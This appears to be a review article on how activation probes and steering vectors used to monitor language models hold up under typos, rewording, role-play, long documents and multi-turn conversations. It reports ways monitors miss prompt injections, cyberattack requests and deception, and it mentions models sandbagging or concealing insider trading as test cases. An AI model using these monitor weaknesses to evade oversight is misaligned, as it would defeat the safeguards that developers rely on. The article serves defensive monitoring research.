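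The study measured truth in three ways. Two were probes on the final token's activation, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), compares the probabilities the model gives to the two possible answers when asked whether the statement is correct.

To measure how unfamiliar a text was, they used perplexity:

$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\left( -\dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i}) \right)$

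where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $u_i$ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as the edits raised perplexity. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship, and the table gives its slope for seven of the models. A more negative slope means AUROC fell faster.

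| Model | True-False, neural probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, neural probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
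| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that Llama 70B is the least robust model and Gemma 3 4B the most, but their numbers are weak evidence for this ranking. They call the slopes standardized, yet the reported values go below −1, which is impossible for a standardized slope with one predictor, so the slopes must be on another scale. The range of perplexities also differs between models, and the same fall in AUROC produces a steeper slope when a model's perplexity varies less between edits.

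A flat slope can also come from a probe that never worked. For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A probe that scored at chance on every version of the text would give this result. Similarly, Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 to begin with.

Translation was the most damaging edit relative to its perplexity. It considerably lowered the neural probe's AUROC in Llama 8B without measurably raising perplexity. Negation had no effect on either probe, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True).

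When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 8B answered correctly, AUROC was higher but still fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. Slopes also differed widely between subjects, at −0.57 for sociology and about −2.0 for world history. But the history questions were roughly ten times as long, which may explain part of this difference.

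### Typos near the token that the probe reads

A probe that reads only one token is vulnerable to typos close to that token. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how far a single typo rotates a model's activations. At the misspelled token, the average rotation was between 43 and 56 degrees across three models. Ten tokens later, it was less than 15% of that.

They then trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious messages, including prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. The probe read the last token of the user's message. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop instead of a question mark. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of malicious messages the probe caught fell from 97.4% to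 85.4%.

David and colleagues compared this probe with others that read more of the message. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious messages caught at the same false alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | A few typos near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, equally weighted | −0.3 | −16.8 |
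| All tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |

A probe that reads every token depends less on any one of them, but a plain average fails when typos are everywhere because it gives damaged tokens as much weight as the rest. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the last token did not help (−12.5 points), so the problem is where the probe reads rather than its simplicity.

Training a last-token probe on messages with random typos reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. David and colleagues reduced it to 0.6 points by adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, retraining the probe to read the end of that text, and removing the text before the model replied. This worked better because most typos were then far enough from where the probe read.

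David and colleagues used the edits near the end as a stress test and do not claim that these edits match what users type. When they tested all their probe designs on datasets left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 before they added typos, so text from a new source was a bigger problem than misspelling.

### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

Researchers usually train a probe on ordinary text and test it on altered text. If the probe fails, the information may have disappeared from the activations, or it may still be there in a form the probe can't detect. Haller and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training new probes on each altered version of the text. When the new probes also did worse, the researchers attributed the drop partly to the model's representations.

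Retraining truth probes helped with negation but not with typos, odd word order or translation. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the information was still in the model's activations and the earlier probes had failed to generalise.

However, when a retrained probe fails, this shows only that the information is hard to find at the token and layer probed. Haller and colleagues probed only the final token, and many statements in True-False are short enough for a random typo to fall within ten tokens of it. Odd word order changes which word comes last. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer that worked best on the original text and used it for the altered text, where another layer might have worked better.

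The results for Llama 70B suggest that the probe was partly responsible for the decline. The neural probe and P(True) were tested on the same statements with the same perplexities, but the probe's AUROC fell about four times as fast on True-False and nearly six times as fast on MMLU. The model could therefore still distinguish many true statements from false ones when the probe no longer could. The choice of layers may be one reason. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from the end and the last, so they tested none between 28 and about 72 in this 80-layer model.

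For the smaller Llama models, P(True) fell faster than the probe, which fits Haller and colleagues' explanation better. But some edits may have removed the information from the text. Five random character changes can make a city's name unrecognisable, and then neither a person nor a model could judge the statement.

Adding more typos makes a text both less familiar and more damaged, so a link between perplexity and AUROC doesn't show which of the two lowers AUROC. Odd word order is a better test of unfamiliarity because the words stay intact, and in that test AUROC fell roughly in line with rising perplexity. But subjects whose questions had higher perplexity to begin with were not consistently less robust. Electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20, while US history had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80.

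To check perplexity as a measure of familiarity, Haller and colleagues counted how often each six-token sequence in the statements appeared in OLMo's public training data. The correlation between these counts and perplexity was −0.69 across 12 versions of True-False, so perplexity accounts for only about half of the variation in familiarity. When they used the counts instead of perplexity, AUROC still fell as the text became less familiar. Translation remains an exception. French text may have low perplexity because the later pieces of a long word are easy to predict from the first, even if the model has read much less French than English.

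An auditor may care less about the cause than about the size of the effect, because probes aren't retrained for each user's typos. A fixed probe can do much worse than a retrained one. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a direction for honesty in five models trained to give wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

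The paper attributes this fall to the change of wording, but swapping synonyms did as much damage as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back. If wording were the only cause, synonym swaps should have done the least damage because they change the sentence least. The questions were also new to the probe, so testing it on the original versions would show how much of the fall came from paraphrasing.

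### Harmful-request probes that learned phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect harm or only the style of the requests in the training set. They trained probes on the last token's activation in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the datasets used for training.

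The same probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two unseen datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They remained 79% to 95% accurate on an unseen dataset of harmless requests, so they were classifying nearly everything as harmless. This is probably because the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, whereas AdvBench consists of harmful instructions. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so the probes may still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

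The main experiment kept the phrasing and removed the harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each harmful request with harmless ones of similar sound or spelling, without changing the grammar or length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", for example. The correct label for these "cleaned" requests is therefore harmless. The paper reports accuracies of 8% to 37%, which means that the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. (A caption describes this as high accuracy on cleaned malicious content, which contradicts the numbers and the rest of the paper.)

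Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests so that they no longer followed the original pattern. The table gives the results for AdvBench.

| Model | Accuracy before cleaning | Cleaned requests wrongly flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

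The meaning was harmless in the last two columns, so the false alarms depended mainly on phrasing. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

This is good evidence that the probes relied on surface cues, but Wang and colleagues left out two checks. They did not paraphrase the harmful originals. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, it would confirm that paraphrasing hides real harm and does not just correct false alarms. They also do not report how many cleaned requests were truly harmless. Replacing words by sound can produce nonsense, as in their example of "lauder clothes" [sic] for "launder money", and a program might leave some of the danger in place.

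A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, so the collections are easy to tell apart by their wording. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may use similar cues, but this part of their argument is weaker, because a probe that truly detected harm would score just as high.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on two harmful and two harmless collections. The failure therefore seems to lie mainly with the probes, though the models were not tested on the cleaned requests, which would have been harder. Asking the question could also affect the result by prompting the model to work out the answer before the last token.

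### Removing format from the training data

Probes for other properties have the same weakness, including those trained to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that when researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, a standard probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. A formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not the general style. As in the two-number example, researchers corrected the problem by training the probe on pairs of prompts in which format no longer predicted the label.

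An easily checked warning sign is that a probe can identify the dataset a text came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends reporting the probe's accuracy at this alongside the main result. In that study of Qwen3-14B, format alone perfectly separated different types of reasoning task, so a perfect score was not evidence of how the model reasoned.

However, probes can detect more than surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 60.5% of requests, compared with 36% to 39% for three classifiers that used only the text. This suggests the probes used information that those classifiers did not. But the probes' accuracy on ordinary requests was 94.0%, so misleading wording still caused many errors.

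### How researchers build a steering vector

A steering vector also starts from labelled examples. Suppose researchers want to make a model more short-sighted. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives the example of a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The researchers run the model on this question with "B" already filled in as the answer, then again with "A", and subtract the second activation from the first. They average the differences over many questions:

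$s = \dfrac{1}{N} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-}) \right]$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_i^{-}$ is the answer that doesn't, and $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. When the model answers a new question, they replace its activation $a$ with $a + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

To measure the effect, they use the scores (logits) that the model gives to the two answers before converting them into probabilities. They calculate the gap

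$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$

with and without steering. If steering raises $m$ from −1.0 to 0.5, the effect is 1.5, and the odds of the short-sighted answer rise by a factor of about 4.5. If $m$ falls instead, steering has made the behaviour less likely.

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets and found that the effects varied widely. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was "A" or "B", even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data.

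Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors built without these instructions usually still worked on these prompts, but less well on average, and for some behaviours they failed. The instructions are meant to change the model's answer, so adding them does not preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Different vectors with similar average effects

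In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how much a steering vector depends on the prompts used to build it. They varied whether the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and a filled-in answer. Using at least one of these gives seven prompt types. With none of them, the two prompts would be identical and the vector would be zero. For each of 36 behaviours, they built a vector from each prompt type in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions per vector, and tested it on 500 other questions.

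The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Sampling can't explain these differences, because two vectors of the same type built from different samples of 200 or more questions had a similarity above 0.99. The least similar pair was only slightly more similar than two random vectors of this length (4,096 numbers), which would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

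This is partly because the researchers recorded activations at positions where the model performs different computations. When the prompt included a filled-in answer, they recorded them at the answer letter, after which the model only has to close the bracket. When it didn't, they recorded them just before the model chose a letter. The researchers also changed the prompts more than ordinary rewording would, by adding or removing whole parts.

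Despite these differences, all seven types strengthened the desired behaviour on average, and none was clearly the best. This can happen if the model's answer depends on only part of each vector. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1/10. If the answer depends only on the first number, both vectors have the same effect on the answer, but they change the rest of the activation differently.

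Despite the average effects, steering moved the model in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the prompt type, and on 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. Braun's thesis adds that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer across prompt types, with many correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual inputs were much lower, and some were negative, meaning that inputs which responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other. Swapping one vector for another with the same average effect could therefore change which users get the intended behaviour.

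Braun also found a way to predict which behaviours would be hard to steer. If the individual differences $\Delta_i = a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})$ point in many directions, they partly cancel out when averaged, so the steering vector is short compared with them. If they all have about the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is

$\overline{\cos(\Delta_i, s)} \approx \dfrac{\lVert s \rVert}{\overline{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}}$

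For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average similarity to the vector of about 0.5. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so the similarity was below 0.25. A developer can calculate this similarity before using the vector. A low value suggests that no single direction represents the behaviour well, and better prompts may not fix that.

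These results come from one model released in 2023 and from questions with two possible answers. Braun and colleagues also tested every vector on prompts in the same format. Neither they nor Tan and colleagues paraphrased the test questions, so it remains unclear how often ordinary rewording would reverse a vector's effect on the same question.

### When the wording determines the measurement

Researchers can also use a difference between average activations as a probe, by measuring how far new activations lie along it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions that other researchers use to measure whether models notice they are being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text.

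Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different framings. As with Braun and colleagues' vectors, adding more examples in the same format would make a direction look stable without making it less dependent on that format.

The choice of framing could even reverse a conclusion. Researchers had published conflicting claims about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found correlations between awareness scores and model size ranging from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the framing. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Four models are a very small sample for a correlation, but each framing gave similar results on separate halves of the test prompts, so random variation between prompts does not explain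 the spread.

Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding more prompts would hardly improve the comparison, because the models' ranking changed with the framing. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs at least nine framings, and more if the models are as similar as they appeared. The prompt set would also need replacing, because a classifier that only counted words could separate its "test" prompts from its "ordinary use" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a test.

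## Probes in new settings: role-play, long documents and multi-turn conversations

Probes in use receive kinds of input that their training data didn't cover, such as role-play, documents of several hundred thousand tokens, and conversations in which the harm emerges over many turns. These inputs differ from the training data more than reworded prompts do. Researchers have used such inputs to test probes for deception and for cyberattack requests, and some AI companies now use probes to monitor their models.

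### Deception probes on role-play

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They presented each of 306 true statements as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. They cut the last five words from each statement (leaving, for example, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as") so that the model could still have finished it truthfully or falsely. The probes read only the reply, which was identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations came from the instruction.

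The researchers found directions either by logistic regression or by subtracting one average activation from the other. They also tried several ways of combining tokens. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on new examples of the same kind and on two unfamiliar datasets.

| Probe | Familiar data | AI Liar | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
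| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Difference of averages, average over tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |

Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best probe on role-play scored 0.706. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, that probe caught only 7.8% of the role-play lies.

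Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the two datasets define deception differently. In AI Liar, the context determines whether a reply is deceptive. For example, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The reply is word for word the same in the honest and deceptive versions, which differ only in the system prompt (the developer's instructions before the conversation). In the deceptive version, the prompt says that the shirt is cotton and that the assistant will earn a reward for selling it.

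Whether an example in the role-play dataset counts as deceptive depends on what the reply says. The honest and deceptive versions of an example share a system prompt, which might describe a student who missed a deadline through poor time management and badly needs an extension. The student admits to managing time poorly in the honest reply and makes up a grandmother's surgery as an excuse in the deceptive one.

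In the training data, as in AI Liar, honest and deceptive replies follow different prompts. A probe could do well on both by detecting prompts that set up a deception, without detecting whether the reply is false. That cue can't separate honest from deceptive replies in role-play, where both follow the same prompt.

This explanation is plausible, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test it separately from other differences between the datasets. The role-play replies are much longer than the training replies (over 80 tokens in their example, compared with seven), and AI Liar has only 54 examples. A better test would keep the student's excuse fixed and change the prompt so that the grandmother really had surgery. If the probe could then tell the true excuse from the false one, the source of the deception would be the likely cause of the drop.

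Probes can also give false positives. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. A model that voices a villain at the user's request says false things without deceiving anybody.

### What a higher score on a larger model can show

Bajwa and Poesio compare their score of 0.706 with the 0.964 that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported for a logistic regression probe on the same role-play dataset. They suggest that the gap is due to model size, since Apollo used Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison shows that a linear probe with similar training can detect lies in role-play.

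This comparison cannot show that model size made the difference, because the studies also differ in other ways. The models come from different releases, and Bajwa and Poesio ran their model at reduced numerical precision. Apollo read layer 22 of 80, while Bajwa and Poesio read layer 12 of 32, which they chose by its score on the training data. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on that data, so those scores were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best for role-play.

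A more direct measurement suggests that model size has a smaller effect. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier study of probes for high-stakes situations, in which the same probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 with 27 billion and 0.916 with 70 billion. The gain from the smallest model to the largest is 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.26 on role-play. Detecting deception may depend more on model size than detecting high stakes does, but other differences between the two studies probably matter too.

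The wording of the training instructions is one possible source of such differences. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while each of the other three factors accounted for at most 2.7%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

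When trained with the standard instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions and 0.721 with the best single alternative.

Natarajan and colleagues got an average of 0.797 by choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset. They made this choice after seeing the test results, so the figure is an upper bound. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception concerns them and train a probe for it. This requires knowing in advance what form the deception will take.

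The activations still contained the relevant information when the probes failed. When the researchers trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

### Generalization as a choice of subspace

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) argues that whether a probe works on new data depends largely on which parts of the activation it can use. The probe in the earlier example learned to detect the phrase "How to" instead of harm. If the number that recorded the phrase had been discarded before training, the probe would have had to use harm instead.

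Real activations have no such labelled numbers, so Yoo and Skapars used principal components. These are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much the training activations vary along them. The researchers kept the first 100 and trained probes on subsets of them (subspaces):

$p(h) = \sigma(w^{\top} U_S^{\top} \tilde{h} + b)$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the activation after rescaling, and the columns of $U_S$ are the components in the chosen subset $S$. The probe does not use any other components.

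They trained on the role-play data, again with Llama 3.1 8B, and tested on reports in which a model conceals insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

| How they made the probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen using labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
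| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Data from the new dataset, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the second row, the researchers started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001, after about 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. The probe's weights still came only from role-play, yet it did almost as well as a probe trained on the new dataset.

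This is good evidence that a suitable subspace exists, but not that an auditor could find it, because the search used the answers. With about 44 quadrillion ways to choose 14 components from 100, it is not very surprising that one works, but testing on examples left out of the search makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Simple rules for choosing the components failed. The components that varied most did poorly on both datasets. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the whole activation, which suggests that the probe relied on features specific to the role-play data. Even the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the new dataset did worse than chance on sandbagging when the weights came from the role-play data.

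Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no labels from the new dataset. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well it would generalize. Using the 19 components with the highest rating in two runs closed 78% of the gap between the first two rows of the table for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

On a third dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods. All the results come from one model and one training dataset. The researchers did not intervene on the components to check that they have the meanings the language model described.

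### A short request in a long document

Length causes a simpler problem, because a probe has to turn thousands of token scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this at Google DeepMind while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. The simplest probe they tested averages the scores:

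$f_{\text{mean}} = \dfrac{1}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens.

Suppose every token of a 20-token harmful request scores 4, ordinary tokens score −1, and a result above 0 sets off an alarm. The table shows the average and two alternatives. The last row is a harmless document in which one stray word, perhaps "exploit" in a code comment, scores 5.

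| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 4.00 | 4 | 4.0 |
| The request in a 10,000-token document | −0.99 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A harmless 10,000-token document | −1.00 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging over all tokens misses the request in the long document because 9,980 harmless tokens outweigh it. Using the highest token score finds the request but also raises a false alarm over the stray word. The ten-token average classifies all three cases correctly.

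Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest token. A small neural network first converts each activation into a shorter vector, $y_j$. The probe then has $H$ heads, each with its own direction $v_h$, and each head picks the token that scores highest along it:

$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \displaystyle\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j} \left[ v_h^{\top} y_j \right]$

Harmless text after the request cannot lower this score, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm.

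Their rolling-window probe uses short averages instead. For one head, with a window of $w$ tokens ending at token $t$,

$\bar{v}_t = \dfrac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight that makes some tokens count more. Kramár and colleagues used ten heads and windows of ten tokens. If all the weights were equal, a single head would give the last column of the table.

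The measured errors follow the same pattern as the invented example. An attention probe uses the same kind of learned weights to average over the whole text.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long documents | Harmless long documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long documents | 1.3% | 1.2% |
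| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The paper says that attention probes raise too many alarms on long texts, but these figures show that they raise too few. Training the attention probe on long documents fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short texts.

The researchers made artificial long documents by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, up to about a million tokens. A ten-token window suits such a compact request, but the test does not measure how well the window would work if the evidence of harm were scattered across a real document.

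### Keeping whole kinds of input out of training

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on some kinds of input that they had left out of both the training data and the validation data used to set the alarm threshold.

| Kind of input | In training? | In validation? |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts on other subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No |
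| Multi-turn conversations about security, harmful and harmless | Yes | No |
| Long documents, harmful and harmless | No | No |
| Attack requests in known jailbreak formats or rewritten as stories | No | No |

Even the familiar kinds of input differed somewhat between validation and test. For example, the short harmless prompts were all about coding in the test but not in validation.

This is a much harder test than setting aside random examples from one collection, but it was not completely blind. The researchers designed the new probes after seeing others fail on long documents, and they compared test results before choosing the rolling-window probe for further study. They also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automatically improving programs. It found a variant of MultiMax without being given that design, but the feedback it received during the search included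 long documents.

Kramár and colleagues combined the errors into one number by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security discussions a weight of 2. They report an overall error of 2.64% for the rolling-window probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they lowered the weight on missed attacks to 1 and reset the threshold, the probe's error was 0.88% and Gemini's was 1.32%. Their claim that probes match or beat language models therefore depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted.

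The overall figures also do not match the printed weights. Applying those weights to the nine separate error rates gives about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the separate rates are a better guide than the overall figures.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe costs very little to run because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model judge. A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and the language model for doubtful ones:

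$f_{\text{cascade}} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$

where $p$ is the probe's score. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, a prompt that scores 0.03 goes through, one that scores 0.97 triggers the safeguard, and one that scores 0.4 goes to the language model.

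A cascade of the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The combination can do better because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of short harmless security questions and the probe 6.7%, but the probe missed more multi-turn attacks.

The exact saving is uncertain. The paper gives both 8% and about 3% as the share of prompts that the lowest-error cascade sent to Flash. The researchers also compared thresholds on the test data, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, and many of the error bars overlap.

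A cascade cannot correct a probe's confident mistakes. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a score below $\tau_1$, the cascade never passes it to the language model. The cascade can therefore help with a new kind of input only if the probe is uncertain about it.

Other companies use similar arrangements. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model and worked well as a first stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer above them.

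### What multi-turn conversations add

Kramár and colleagues did not solve the problem of multi-turn attacks. Their attack conversations began with harmless or ambiguous security questions and gradually became malicious, while their harmless conversations stayed on similar subjects.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 63.3% | 8.2% |
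| Rolling-window probe | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The rolling-window probe missed these attacks three times as often as short ones (8.6%). The moving-average probe missed few of them but also flagged most harmless conversations. All the false alarm rates are multiples of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations, each of which shifts the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

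Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples that the paper lists were multi-turn attacks, so more training data might have helped, and the design of the probes may not be the main cause. Kramár and colleagues tested only users' inputs, and did not test whether a probe could detect an attack partway through a conversation.

A short window can detect harm that builds up gradually only if the model carries the earlier turns forward into the later activations. In that case, an innocent-looking final question would have a different activation after a suspicious conversation than it would have alone. *NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes measuring the change directly:

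$v_t = \dfrac{a(p_{1:t}) - a(p_{1:t-1})}{\Delta t}$

where $a(p_{1:t})$ is the activation after the first $t$ turns. This "activation velocity" may reveal a drift that no single turn shows, but an innocent change of subject would also move the activation. The probe still has to learn which movements matter.

Probes for other properties also do worse on conversations. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations from single messages written by GPT-4o, then tested them on real conversations between people and an assistant. AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attention probe caught 94.4% of high-stakes messages but only 7.3% of high-stakes conversations. The conversations differed from the training messages both in having more turns and in being real rather than synthetic.

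### Finding the harmful part of a long session

A single label for a whole conversation can mislead a probe during training, because most of a harmful conversation may be harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces this problem with a loss that gives more weight to the tokens that currently score highest:

$L = \displaystyle\sum_t \alpha_t \, \ell(s_t, y), \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(s / \eta)$

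Here $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the usual loss for one token, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe can then give the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score without a large penalty.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, went further and labelled the parts of each conversation separately. Their probe monitors Beam, a model from their employer, Reflection AI. They trained it on 52,387 sessions, mostly of AI agents using tools, with a median length of 18,600 tokens. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled over a million of them as harmful or harmless. The probe updates a running summary of the session at every token.

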